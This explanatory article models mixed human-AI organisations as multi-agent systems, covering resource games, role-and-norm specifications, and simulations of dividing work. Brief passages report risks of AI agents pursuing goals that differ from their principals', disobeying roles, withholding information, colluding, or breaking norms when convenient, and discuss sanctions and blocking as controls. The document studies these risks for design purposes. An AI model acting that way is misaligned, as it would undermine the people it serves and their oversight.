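# Mixed human-AI organisations as multi-agent systems: coordination, competition and safety

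## What does it mean to model a mixed human-AI organisation as a multi-agent system?

A mixed human-AI organisation is a firm, laboratory, clinic or public agency in which people and artificial intelligence (AI) agents both hold roles and make decisions that affect its results. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, together with the environment and rules they share. To model the organisation this way, an analyst lists its members and describes what each knows, what each may do, and what each gains from every combination of their choices. The analyst can then work out what the group is likely to do, including outcomes that no member wants.

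Organisations of this kind exist, but most connect their agents only loosely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. Many of these organisations used several AI agents, but few had deliberately connected them except in programming, where one agent often hands subtasks to others. Agents that serve different employees can still interact through the documents, calendars and code that their users share.

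According to IEEE's overview *Multiagent systems*, the field grew out of distributed artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when researchers saw that a single agent solving one large problem was a poor model of distributed scheduling or electronic commerce. Much of the early work concerned groups of software agents or robots. Nicholas Jennings and colleagues later extended the idea to include people, calling these mixed groups "human-agent collectives". Their main example was a disaster zone in which rescuers, local volunteers and unmanned aircraft form a team for one task, revise the plan together and then disband. Control passes back and forth between the people and the aircraft, which search on their own until they meet a difficulty and a person takes over.

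Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, used the term "mixed-agent groups" for much the same thing. They explained that older designs treated everyone else, including people, as part of an agent's environment. A program that works with people also needs to represent what they believe and what they may do next. Gal and Grosz also conceded that laboratory success had not yet led to large-scale deployment.

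### Agents, principals and organisations

There is no agreed definition of an agent. In the foundational textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2008) declined to give a precise definition even of a multi-agent system, because the existing definitions contradict one another. They settled for "multiple autonomous entities with either diverging information or diverging interests, or both". A workable definition of an agent is a person or program that observes, decides and acts. Gal and Grosz describe the usual cycle, in which the agent acts, observes how the world has changed, revises its beliefs and picks its next action. A scientist or a program that reads last night's results and changes tonight's experiment goes through this cycle.

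Most AI agents now used in offices run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. Reid and colleagues divide such an agent into three parts: the model, which plans; the "harness", software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it; and the "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not count as an agent because it lacks this feedback loop. When they write that an agent "plans" or "negotiates", they mean that its output would pass for planning or negotiating if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent. They count every running copy, or instance, as a separate agent because each has its own context.

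A principal is the person or group an agent acts for. An employee's principal is the employer. An AI agent may act for one employee, a team or the whole firm. Two copies of the same model in one firm can therefore work towards conflicting goals if they serve different people.

An organisation needs shared rules as well as interaction. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents on the open internet that trade and exchange messages through improvised channels do not form a society, however often they meet, because they have no shared rules about which actions are allowed, what information is visible, how to settle conflicts and what follows a violation. The argument concerns groups made only of AI agents, but the criterion applies equally well to a firm, which also has roles. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian,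 Gabison and colleagues, 2025) says that an organisation's structure sets out roles, responsibilities and relationships, and so shapes how information travels and who decides.

### The organisation as a list

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) formally describes an all-AI team as a triple (M, E, P), where M is the set of models, E is the communication links between them, and P is the prompts that give each model its role. At each time step, every model produces an output from its context, which consists of its inbox and its own past outputs. The output contains messages, which travel along the links into other models' contexts, and possibly an action.

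The triple leaves out much of what matters once people join, including whom each member serves, the limits on shared equipment, and what anyone stands to gain. A longer list includes these. In the invented example below, a research department's people and AI agents share ten machine-hours of computing a night.

| Entry | What it records | In the research department |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every person and every running AI agent | A head of department, two team leaders, one AI agent for each team |
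| Principals | Whom each member acts for | Each AI agent acts for its team leader; the leaders and the head act for the laboratory |
| Information | What each member can observe | Each team knows how urgent its own experiments are, but not the other's |
| Permitted actions | What each member may do | An AI agent may request hours and start jobs; only the head may change the rules |
| Resources | What members share, with capacities | Ten machine-hours a night; one hour of the head's attention each morning |
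| Rules | How actions lead to outcomes | The larger request goes first; equal requests that do not fit take turns, and each switch wastes time |
| Payoffs | What each member gains from each outcome | The value of the experiments that finish |

The *Multiagent Systems* chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* similarly assumes that each agent has its own information and its own utility (a number for how good an outcome is for it), and that the outcome depends on what all of them do. In practice, the parts that are hard to specify are the rules and the payoffs. Researchers have built formal languages of roles and norms to describe the rules, but an analyst usually has to guess the payoffs. A leader's payoff may include credit and promotion. An AI agent's payoff represents the objective its instructions and training have actually given it, which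 may differ from the one its principal intended.

### How people and AI agents differ as members

The list has the same columns for a person and a program, but the entries differ, mainly because a program can be copied. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper by economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, treats the supply of human skill as fixed, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI agent for the price of the computing. Members can therefore choose how many members there are. Suppose the department divides its ten hours equally among all running AI agents. With one agent each, both teams get five hours. If Team A starts three more copies, each of the five agents gets two hours, so Team A gets eight. Dividing the hours by principal instead of by agent would prevent this.

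Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw in a specification can recur identically in every copy of an AI agent, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. They add that an error can pass through a chain of AI agents before anyone has time to step in.

The comparison between human and AI memory is less one-sided than it looks. Human attention and memory are limited, and much of what an experienced person knows is never written down, so details are lost whenever work passes from one person to another. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one model could avoid this by passing on their complete working state, but the same paper cites tests in which groups of current AI agents lose context at handovers.

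Copies of an AI system can share an objective, but it need not be the firm's. Imas and colleagues contrast copies that carry out a common objective with people, who have careers to look after. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) stress in a law article, *How to Count AIs*, that an AI agent's working goals come from training, instructions and accumulated memory, which no person fully controls, and can depart from what its user wants. Copies that agree with one another may therefore all be pursuing the wrong goal. When copies serve rival principals, their shared origin does not reconcile their conflicting instructions.

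The two kinds of member differ most in legal responsibility. A person can lose a job or pay damages, but neither threat applies to a program that may no longer exist next week, so legal responsibility is traced to someone behind it. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying every action of an AI agent to a human principal. They think this is insufficient because principals will not see or control everything their agents do. They also want "thick" identification, which would sort AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals so that sanctions could fall on the agents' own resources. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the only key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Without waiting for this dispute to be settled, a firm should name a principal to answer for each AI agent on its own list and treat any missing name as a fault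 in the organisation.

### Two teams, ten hours

Suppose now that each team can request either 5 or 8 hours for tonight, and neither learns the other's request before making its own. We treat each team as a single player, assuming its AI agent requests exactly what its leader would want. The payoffs are illustrative, in units of finished work, with Team A's first.

| | Team B requests 5 | Team B requests 8 |
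|---|---|---|
| **Team A requests 5** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Team A requests 8** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both teams request five hours, the requests fit exactly. If only one team requests eight, it goes first and leaves the other team two hours, in which it can finish very little. If both request eight, the machine switches between their jobs all night and wastes part of its time.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given the others' choices. If Team B requests 5, Team A gets 5 by requesting 5 and 7 by requesting 8. If Team B requests 8, Team A gets 1 by requesting 5 and 3 by requesting 8. Team A's best response is therefore 8 in both cases, and by symmetry so is Team B's.

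A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Writing u for a player's payoff and listing Team A's request first, (8, 8) is an equilibrium if u_A(8, 8) ≥ u_A(5, 8) and u_B(8, 8) ≥ u_B(8, 5). Both hold, since 3 ≥ 1. The pair (5, 5) is not an equilibrium, because either team could raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by requesting 8. The game's only equilibrium is the worst outcome for the department. The group outcome, which is the total payoff to all members, is 10 when both teams request 5, 8 when only one does, and 6 when neither does.

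This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma. Obedient AI agents do not remove it, since each team's agent can serve its leader faithfully and the department still ends up with 6. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in general, aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

The equilibrium depends on the payoffs in the table and on the strong assumptions that the teams choose once, know the payoffs and care only about their own. Teams that face this choice every night can copy each other's previous request, and may well settle on 5 hours. The head can also change the game by charging more than 2 units for an 8-hour request, which would make 5 the best response in every case. But the charge would also penalise a team that really needs 8 hours that night. To spare that team, the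 head would need an allocation rule that still works when teams exaggerate their needs.

### Coordination, cooperation and competition

Coordination means fitting actions together. If the two teams only have to avoid starting their jobs at the same moment, they can go in either order as long as they settle on one. Agents can coordinate without being a team. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driverless car, which has to fit its movements to those of other drivers and pedestrians but shares no destination with them. In the models Gal and Grosz describe, teamwork requires an overarching goal that all participants share.

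Cooperation means giving something up for the benefit of the group. In the request game, a team that requests 5 instead of 8 loses 2 units and the other team gains 4, whatever the other team requests. The department therefore gains 2, none of which goes to the team that made the sacrifice. In competition, one side gains what the other loses. The teams compete for machine-hours on a full night, when an extra hour for Team A is an hour less for Team B, but the whole game is not purely competitive, because the teams' combined total varies between 6 and 10 units depending on what they request.

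*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that in most practical applications agents must cooperate on shared tasks while competing for limited resources, and that an agent can then do well on its own measures at the organisation's expense, for instance by leaving work to others. The argument is based on incentives, and the paper doesn't report how often such failures occur.

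The distinctions also help diagnose failures. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict when they fail because their goals differ. A shared calendar may fix miscoordination, but it will do little to resolve a conflict between two teams that both want eight hours. Their remaining category, collusion, is unwelcome cooperation, such as supposed competitors in a market keeping prices up together.

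### Systems to run and simulations to explain

Engineers build a multi-agent system to get work done. In the department, it would consist of the actual AI agents, the scheduler and the people who use them, and it would succeed if experiments finished on time and within the rules. An agent-based model, by contrast, is a simulation for studying group behaviour. A researcher gives each agent a decision rule, lets the agents interact and observes what the group does. The decision rules can be very crude. In 1971 Thomas Schelling used coins on graph paper to represent residents choosing where to live, and models of this type produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods even when the residents are fairly tolerant.

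The same list can serve either purpose. In an agent-based model of the department, a researcher might have each simulated team request an extra hour after any night on which its job failed to finish, then run the model for a thousand nights to see whether requests gradually rise. The simulation shows whether teams following this simple rule ever reach the calculated equilibrium, where no team would have reason to change its request, and how long they take. The result depends on the rule, though, and a rule that reproduces the department's overcrowded nights may still misdescribe how its leaders and their AI agents decide.

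## How can roles, authority and rules be written down?

The research department's list summarises its rules briefly, which is enough to calculate an equilibrium but not to run the department. It omits who may start a night's run, whose orders each AI agent follows, and what happens when somebody breaks a rule. Since the 1990s, researchers have developed formal models for recording such things. They designed the models mainly for software agents, but the models describe positions without specifying who fills them, so a person can hold one too.

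### Groups, roles and plans

Jacques Ferber and Olivier Gutknecht published the agent-group-role model in 1998 under the name AALAADIN. In this model, an agent is anything that acts and communicates, a group is a set of agents, and a role is the function an agent performs in a group. An agent may belong to several groups, but it can send messages only to agents that share a group with it. In the research department, each team would be a group, and the head, the two AI agents and a scheduling program would form another. Team A's leader could then reach the scheduler only through the team's AI agent. The model makes no assumptions about how an agent reasons, so it can include both people and programs.

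AALAADIN records who belongs where but not how the group achieves its goals. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, observed that most models of the time covered either structure or plans. Agents with plans but no roles have no guidance when none of the plans fits, while those with roles but no plans must work out how to cooperate from scratch each time. Their own model, MOISE+, has a structural part, a functional part and a deontic part, which connects the other two by stating duties and permissions.

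The structural part lists roles, links and groups. A role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts on joining a group. Roles can inherit from one another. In a football team, for example, an attacker is a kind of player, so the coach's authority over players extends to attackers. Links connect one role to another. An acquaintance link lets an agent in the first role keep information about an agent in the second, a communication link also lets it send messages, and an authority link also lets it give orders. A group specification sets how many agents may hold each role. An agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible.

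The functional part is a tree of goals. A plan breaks a goal into subgoals, and agents either pursue all of them, in sequence or in parallel, or choose exactly one. A plan can also have a success rate, such as 0.85, which changes with experience. The designer groups goals into missions. An agent that accepts a mission commits to all the goals in it, but pursues each one only after the goals that come before it in the sequence.

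The deontic part consists of permissions and obligations. The permission per(role, mission, time) allows whoever holds the role to take on the mission during the stated period, and the obligation obl(role, mission, time) requires them to do so. Anything obligatory is also permitted.

### One night in the department

The table below describes the department in this style. The scheduler is a program that divides the ten machine-hours between the teams.

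| Part | Entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Head, leader, team agent, scheduler; all but the head inherit from "staff" | A rule about staff covers leaders and programs alike |
| Groups | Department: one head, one scheduler, two teams. Team: one leader, one team agent | A team cannot gain hours by running extra copies of its agent |
| Authority links | Head to staff; leader to the agent in the same team | A leader cannot give orders to the other team's agent |
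| Communication links | Staff to head; team agent to scheduler and back | The two teams' agents may not message each other |
| Plan | Collect both requests, then allocate the hours, then run the jobs, then review the results | The scheduler waits until both requests are in |
| Permission | A leader may open the night between 4 and 5 p.m. | Nobody has to hold a run every night |
| Obligations | Team agents must request hours and run jobs; the scheduler must allocate; the head must review in the morning | These duties begin once a leader opens the night |

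*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes role allocation failure, in which a necessary role is missing, too many agents take the same role, or the wrong agent holds a role. Limits on the number of agents in each role guard against the first two problems, but they don't ensure that the agent in a role is good at the job.

At half past four, Team A's leader opens the night, and the other members' obligations take effect. Team A's agent asks the scheduler for eight hours, as its leader instructed, and Team B's agent asks for five. The scheduler's plan lets it either grant both requests or serve the larger one first. The requests add up to 13 hours and only ten are available, so Team A gets its eight and Team B gets the remaining two. The agents run their jobs, and the head reads the results the next morning.

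Everyone has followed the specification, yet the department gets 8 units of finished work when it could have had 10. To prevent this, the head could change the agents' goal from "a request is in" to "an accurate request is in", which would oblige them to ask only for what their experiments need. The head could do this without changing the roles or links, because MOISE+ specifies goals separately from them. But this change only states the new obligation. Hübner and colleagues left open how an agent would come to follow the norms, or why it might not.

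### Blocking a breach or punishing it

Software can support a norm through regimentation or enforcement. Hübner (2009), in *Organisational Programming*, lists both among the functions of the software that runs a MOISE+ organisation. Regimentation makes a breach impossible. For example, the scheduler can refuse any job that exceeds its allocation, and the messaging system can lack a channel between the two teams' agents. Enforcement leaves a breach possible, but somebody detects and sanctions it. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier built S-MOISE+, a framework that ensures that agents running on it follow the specified constraints. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting* instead added sanctions to the MOISE+ model, for agents that make contracts online.

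Regimentation works only if the software can detect a breach before it happens. A scheduler can count hours and copies, but it can't detect that a team has asked for eight hours to run a five-hour experiment. The head would have to compare the hours each team requested with the hours it used, and cut the next allocation of any team that regularly asked for too much. Even then, a team could hide the excess by keeping the machine busy with pointless jobs.

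People often need rules of this second, breakable sort because they also act outside the software. The two leaders can agree on their requests over lunch even if their AI agents have no way to communicate. Blocking also prevents justified exceptions, such as rerunning a failed safety test at midnight without an allocation. If the rule is breakable, a leader can run the test and explain why the next morning, and the head can waive the sanction.

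Language-model agents need enforcement for a different reason. The model may not follow a norm written in its prompt. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that books conference travel. It might choose a flight home after the last session on one trip, but on the next choose a flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. Good past behaviour therefore does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule. They propose building a conventional agent with explicit goals that uses the language model only for parts of the work and can check each result. They judged that current AI agent systems did not model norms, institutions or roles at all.

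Dignum and Dignum also warn that other agents may act on a bad result long before the user notices, leaving many steps to undo. It therefore makes sense to block irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, and to use sanctions for breaches the department can repair. The sanction also has to affect someone who would lose something by it, such as the leader of a team whose hours the head cuts.

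In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) recommends combining restrictions with checks so that an AI group can be reliable even if some members are not. Compartmentalisation, a form of regimentation, limits what each agent can see. In adversarial review, agents look for faults in one another's work, which helps detect the breaches that remain.

### Rules for agents that arrive from outside

MOISE+ suits organisations whose members accept the roles as written. In a marketplace, however, participants have their own goals and nobody can inspect their programs. Researchers in Barcelona, among them Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and Marc Esteva, developed electronic institutions for this situation, using a fish auction as their model. The designer divides the business into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specifies which messages each role may send in each scene. Every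 participant communicates with the institution through a program called a governor, which passes on only permitted messages. The governor blocks bids made after the auction has closed, for example, but doesn't prevent an agent from bidding foolishly while it is open.

OperA, Virginia Dignum's model of agent societies, adds individual contracts. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes its three layers. An organisational model fixes the available roles and norms. While the system runs, a social model records which agents have taken which roles, and an interaction model records what they have agreed to do for one another, including rewards and penalties. If the department hired an outside firm's AI agent as an analyst, the role could stay the same while the contract limited that agent to three hours a night. The layers specify how an agent should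 behave towards others, but not how it works internally.

These models treat people as one more kind of agent. In *An organizational theory for multi-agent interactions*, people guide the objectives, language models act as consultants and mediators, and narrower programs carry out specialised tasks. Groups form around topics and change as interests change. The paper illustrates the model with scenarios from emergency response, healthcare research and finance, but does not test it in a working organisation.

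### Choosing a shape

A specification language can describe many kinds of organisation, good and bad. Horling and Lesser compared the main forms that multi-agent researchers had used and concluded that none suits every situation. The table covers five of these forms.

| Form | How it works | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Information travels up, orders travel down | Large problems that divide into parts | Delays and bottlenecks; a failure at the top can affect everyone |
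| Team | Members share a goal and keep one another informed | Tasks that need several agents' abilities | Heavy communication |
| Coalition | Agents join forces for one purpose, then separate | Strength in numbers, such as bargaining power | Forming the group may cost more than it gains |
| Federation | Each group deals with outsiders through one intermediary | Matching and translating between unlike agents | The intermediary can become a bottleneck |
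| Market | Agents bid for tasks or goods | Allocation and pricing | Collusion; bidding and choosing winners can be complex |

The depth of a hierarchy involves a trade-off between accuracy and workload. Horling and Lesser describe an experiment by Yadgar and colleagues in which thousands of sensors tracked moving targets. Shorter hierarchies tracked the targets more accurately because the data was merged fewer times, while taller ones put far less work on any single agent. In a mixed organisation, the agent at the top may be a person with one free hour a day. Adding layers would reduce how much that person has to review, but they would then make decisions from information that had been summarised several times.

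Teams avoid some of this loss by giving every member an understanding of the joint task. In an electricity management system that Nicholas Jennings studied, diagnostic agents without this understanding wasted effort and failed to pass on useful findings. Members of a federation need less shared knowledge because they communicate only with their intermediary, so an old program and a new one can work together without sharing a language.

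Markets work well if participants bid what a good is worth to them. In the trading system Kasbah, buyers gradually raised their offers until one reached a price the seller would accept. Buyers could lower the final price by agreeing to raise their offers more slowly.

Real organisations mix these forms. Each AI agent in the department has two superiors, its team leader and the head, so part of the department is what Horling and Lesser call a matrix organisation. An agent with two superiors needs a way to handle contradictory orders, which the specification above does not provide. MOISE+ lets the designer rank missions, which would settle conflicts between two tasks but not between two people's instructions about the same task.

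The survey covers software agents and robots and predates language-model agents. Its comparisons are mostly qualitative, so they give reasons to try a structure but don't measure how much overhead it would add in a modern office.

### Do AI teams face the same problems as firms?

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group of agents with a goal must solve the same basic problems, whatever the agents are made of. This gives a general reason to expect lessons from firms to apply to multi-agent AI systems. In 2014, Phanish Puranam, Oliver Alexy and Markus Reitzig published a list of four such problems that is well known in organisation science: dividing work into tasks, allocating the tasks, providing rewards and providing information.

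For evidence, the INSEAD paper turns to a catalogue of failures that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it, the catalogue organises 1,642 execution traces, which are records of AI agents at work, from seven software frameworks. A language model labelled the traces. The catalogue has 14 failure modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes in more detail:

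- System design issues include breaking a task or role specification and having no clear condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment includes restarting a conversation, drifting off the task and ignoring another agent's input.
- Task verification failures are missing or incorrect checks of the results.

One failure mode in the catalogue is disobeying a role. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives the example of an analyst that behaves like a coder. According to the INSEAD paper, the catalogue's failures sort "almost perfectly" into the universal problems of organising.

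Almost every failure in the catalogue fits a category from organisation science, which could help an engineer decide where to look when an AI team goes wrong. The fit is weaker evidence that the theory explains the failures, because a heading as broad as "providing information" can cover most breakdowns between agents, and the failures were already known when they were sorted. A harder test would be to predict a team's failures from its design. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from a small experiment that such predictions are feasible.

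The catalogue's categories are also loose, which makes an almost perfect fit weaker evidence. *Autonomous Repair* describes mode 2.4 as withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* uses the same number for agents that come to interpret the same target differently. The second paper also found that one of its three case studies did not fit any single mode cleanly.

The traces also come from all-AI teams whose members share a workspace and a program that directs them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared the catalogue with failures among agents that serve separate principals and hold private information. Some of those failures were not in the catalogue. Conversely, some failures in the catalogue (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) depended on a shared process and did not arise when each agent kept its own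 context. The department's two AI agents serve different leaders and cannot see each other's information, so the catalogue probably misses some of the ways they could fail. Even if the problems are universal, the INSEAD paper leaves open which solutions will work for AI agents.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like people in firms, they divide work, coordinate, follow routines and produce joint results. But human organisations also depend on motivation, trust, professional identity and moral accountability, whereas an AI group's behaviour is sustained by prompts, memory, tools and permissions. A committee of AI agents may also lack the varied experience that makes a human committee useful, and may produce several versions of the same mistake.

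Liu attributes many failures to "contextual transaction cost", the burden of keeping information usable as it passes between agents. This includes the time and computing that messages take, the details lost in summaries and the effort of checking. In a simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, a pipeline, a hierarchy and a debating committee all did worse than a single agent. A group that used a shared memory did better, and a group that changed its structure to suit the task did best, with an efficiency score 89% above the single agent's.

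Tests with commercial models did not reproduce that ranking. In 12 runs of each arrangement, the single agent scored 81.4 for efficiency, against 53.6 for the adaptive group and 45.1 for the shared-memory group. The shared-memory group scored slightly higher for quality, at 94.1 against 92.0, but its coordination overhead was much higher. The simulation's results depend on the overheads and benefits Liu built into it, the runs with commercial models were few, and neither test included people. Together, the results give reason to doubt that a human organisation chart will work unchanged for AI agents, but they do not establish which structure is best.

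Liu proposes that mixed organisations design the boundary between their human and AI members, and he calls this boundary an "interface organization". It specifies which AI outputs may enter human work, what evidence must come with them and which decisions a person must make. In the department, the head could require each AI agent to attach its job logs to the morning report and allow only a team leader to decide whether to publish a result.

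### Separating roles from procedure

Many software frameworks for AI teams combine roles and working procedure in one design, so changing the procedure means rebuilding the team. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately. It represents an organisation as a tuple O = (R, μ, κ, ρ). R is the set of roles, and μ assigns an AI model to each. κ is the way members coordinate, such as direct supervision or standard procedures. ρ labels each role responsible, accountable, consulted or informed, with at most one role accountable.

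A protocol, π, is the procedure that turns the members' contributions into a result, for instance by voting or debate. It takes a task, a team and a shared message board as inputs. Any organisation can run with any protocol because all protocols receive the team in the same form. Chen and colleagues prove that the parts fit together, but do not claim that every combination works well.

The separation let them test the "accountable" label on its own. They kept the roles, models and coordination method the same and gave the label to the chair, the critic or nobody. Under voting and debate, average scores on mathematics problems differed by no more than 0.04 between the three versions, because neither protocol uses the label.

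In a protocol called Blender, the agent labelled accountable writes the final answer. Moving that label from the chair to the critic, which ran on a different model, raised the average score on HotpotQA, a set of reading questions, from 0.34 to 0.42, and the score was higher in all three repeats. The label had an effect because it changed which model wrote the answer. But the model that scored better alone was not reliably the better one to write the team's answer, so it was hard to predict which agent should have the label. The result also exposes a flaw in the formal argument, whose proof assumes that protocols cannot see the accountability labels.

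Chen and colleagues also trained a program to choose a protocol for each task. It chose the best one in 82% of the last 50 rounds, but in a simulation where they had set each protocol's quality in advance. The tests with real models used only ten questions for each score, and no protocol beat the best single model. None of the tasks required human approval, so the experiments do not show how the label would affect a person who was given it and had something to lose from a wrong answer.

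## What do simulations say about dividing work between people and AI?

Researchers can use agent-based models to compare many more ways of dividing work than a firm could try with its own staff. They have simulated mixed organisations to study which tasks should go to people, which should go to AI agents, and who should work first. The results depend heavily on the decision rules they give the simulated workers.

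### Building a model

The researcher first chooses the agents and their starting characteristics. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each simulated person has a level of trust, expertise and stress, and each robot has a level of reliability, transparency and warmth. The program draws each person's expertise at random from a bell curve centred on 60.

Decision rules determine what each agent does with what it observes. A simple rule might have a person hand a task to a robot whenever trust exceeds 50. The task environment supplies the work and determines how well each choice turns out. In the trust model, tasks vary in difficulty and in whether they require collaboration. A schedule sets the order of events. Each step in the trust model represents about a minute, and a typical run lasts 2,000 steps, or about 33 hours of simulated work.

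Because chance affects every run, the researcher repeats the simulation many times and averages an outcome, such as the number of finished tasks. Changing one setting and repeating the runs shows how that setting affects the outcome in the model. More runs make the average more precise, but they cannot correct a wrong decision rule.

This way of studying firms draws heavily on the work of Richard Cyert and James March, who in 1963 described companies as following routines and looking for alternatives close to existing practice when results were disappointing. In 1972 Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen simulated organisations as "garbage cans" in which problems and solutions meet partly by chance. Later work in computational organisation theory still assumed that members search with limited knowledge and do not calculate the best choice.

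### How a search gets stuck

The NK model is a standard way to represent such a search. Stuart Kauffman developed it for biology, and Daniel Levinthal brought it into organisation research in 1997 with *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. An organisation faces N decisions, each with two options, written 0 and 1. Each decision contributes to performance, and the size of its contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other decisions. Overall performance is the average of the contributions:

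f = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Suppose a team in the research department has three decisions to make (N = 3), each of which depends on one other (K = 1):

- **Design:** the leader designs the experiments (0) or the AI agent does (1). The contribution also depends on how the team checks results.
- **Checking:** the leader checks results by hand (0) or automated tests do it (1). The contribution also depends on the size of the jobs.
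- **Job size:** the team runs a few large jobs (0) or many small ones (1). The contribution also depends on who designs them.

The table gives invented values for all eight combinations. The digits in the first column follow the order of the list.

| Combination | Design contributes | Checking contributes | Job size contributes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
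| 010 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 001 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 110 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 101 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 011 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 111 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The team starts at 000, which scores 6, tries one change at a time and keeps a change only if performance rises. If the AI agent takes over design, it produces more experiments than the leader can check by hand, and performance falls to 5. Automating the checks alone also lowers it to 5, and switching to small jobs alone lowers it to 4. The search therefore stops at 000, which is a local peak because it beats every combination one change away. The best combination, 111, scores 8. The team can reach it by changing design and checking together, which raises performance to 7, and then switching to small jobs.

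A firm could fall into this trap by trying AI agents in one role at a time and judging each trial separately. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same dependence. A software team can draft 4 changes a day, review 5 and integrate 9, so it completes 4. Doubling drafting capacity raises output only to 5, because review becomes the bottleneck. Raising only review capacity, to 8, leaves output at 4, but making both changes raises it to 8.

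When K is 0, there is no such trap, because the best option for each decision doesn't depend on the others. Higher values of K tend to produce more local peaks. At the maximum, K = N − 1, changing one decision alters every contribution. Researchers usually draw the contributions at random and compare search rules across thousands of the resulting landscapes. Levinthal found that an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect when there are several peaks, because the starting point influences which peak the organisation finds.

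However, the average over thousands of random landscapes does not describe any particular firm. The standard model also keeps the landscape fixed, but a competitor's move or a new AI model could change which combination is best.

### Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation

Sen and Jakkaraju's 2025 simulation of human-AI work, since revised, uses the letters N and K with different meanings. A task is a chain of N steps, such as the successive judgments in an insurance application. A worker resolves each step well (1) or badly (0), and the payoff is the share of steps resolved well. K is the number of past results that influence the next one. Decisions no longer affect what other decisions contribute to the payoff, so the model has no local peaks of the kind in the table above.

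Both simulated workers take a weighted average of their last K results, and the next step goes well if that average is at least 0.5. The simulated person gives the oldest result a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on, so recent results count most. The simulated AI agent weights all K results equally. Suppose each has the history 1, 1, 0, 0, from oldest to newest, where 1 is a good result and 0 a bad one. The person's average is (1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0 + 4×0) / 10 = 0.3, so the next step goes badly. The AI agent's average is 2/4 = 0.5, so its next step goes well. The person's rule switches quickly between good and bad results, while the AI agent's rule tends to prolong a run of either. A third, "memoryless" rule decides every step by a fair coin toss.

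In a modular task, the person and the AI agent work separately and pool their results. In a sequenced task, the second worker starts with the first C results of the other as its history. Sen and Jakkaraju always gave the AI agent more steps than the person, from slightly more to over 15 times as many. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and averaged the two workers' payoffs.

| Arrangement | When it did best | What weakened it |
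|---|---|---|
| Modular | The AI agent had about 5 times as many steps, and the person's K was less than half the AI agent's | Similar or very unequal numbers of steps |
| AI agent first | The person inherited few results | C more than twice the AI agent's K, especially when the AI agent had over 5 times as many steps |
| Person first, after good work | The AI agent weighted its history equally | A very long AI task, in which the inherited results drop out of memory |
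| Person first, after poor work | The AI agent used coin tosses, by a modest margin | Passing on many of the person's results |

At the best modular settings, the mixed pair did better than two simulated people or two simulated AI agents on the same tasks. The two kinds of worker complement each other there only in that each does the part its rule suits. In the results for single workers, the person's rule did best when K was small and got worse as K grew, while equal weighting gained from a longer memory. In this model, it therefore makes sense to replace the person with an AI agent for steps that depend on a long history.

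When the AI agent went first, much of its work was wasted because the person's rule gives so much weight to the last few results. Even where this arrangement did well, the AI agent generated over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the person used. The best results in the simulation came from putting a successful person first, which gave an average joint payoff of 0.68, compared with a maximum of 0.43 when the AI agent went first. Sen and Jakkaraju conclude that firms with strong human experts should be wary of "AI-first" designs.

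### How much of this follows from the rules?

Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that the advantage of putting an expert first comes largely from arithmetic, because an agent that averages its history will produce more successes if it inherits mostly successes. They argue that the simulation also shows the limits of this effect, including how many results the person must pass on and how quickly those results fade from the AI agent's memory.

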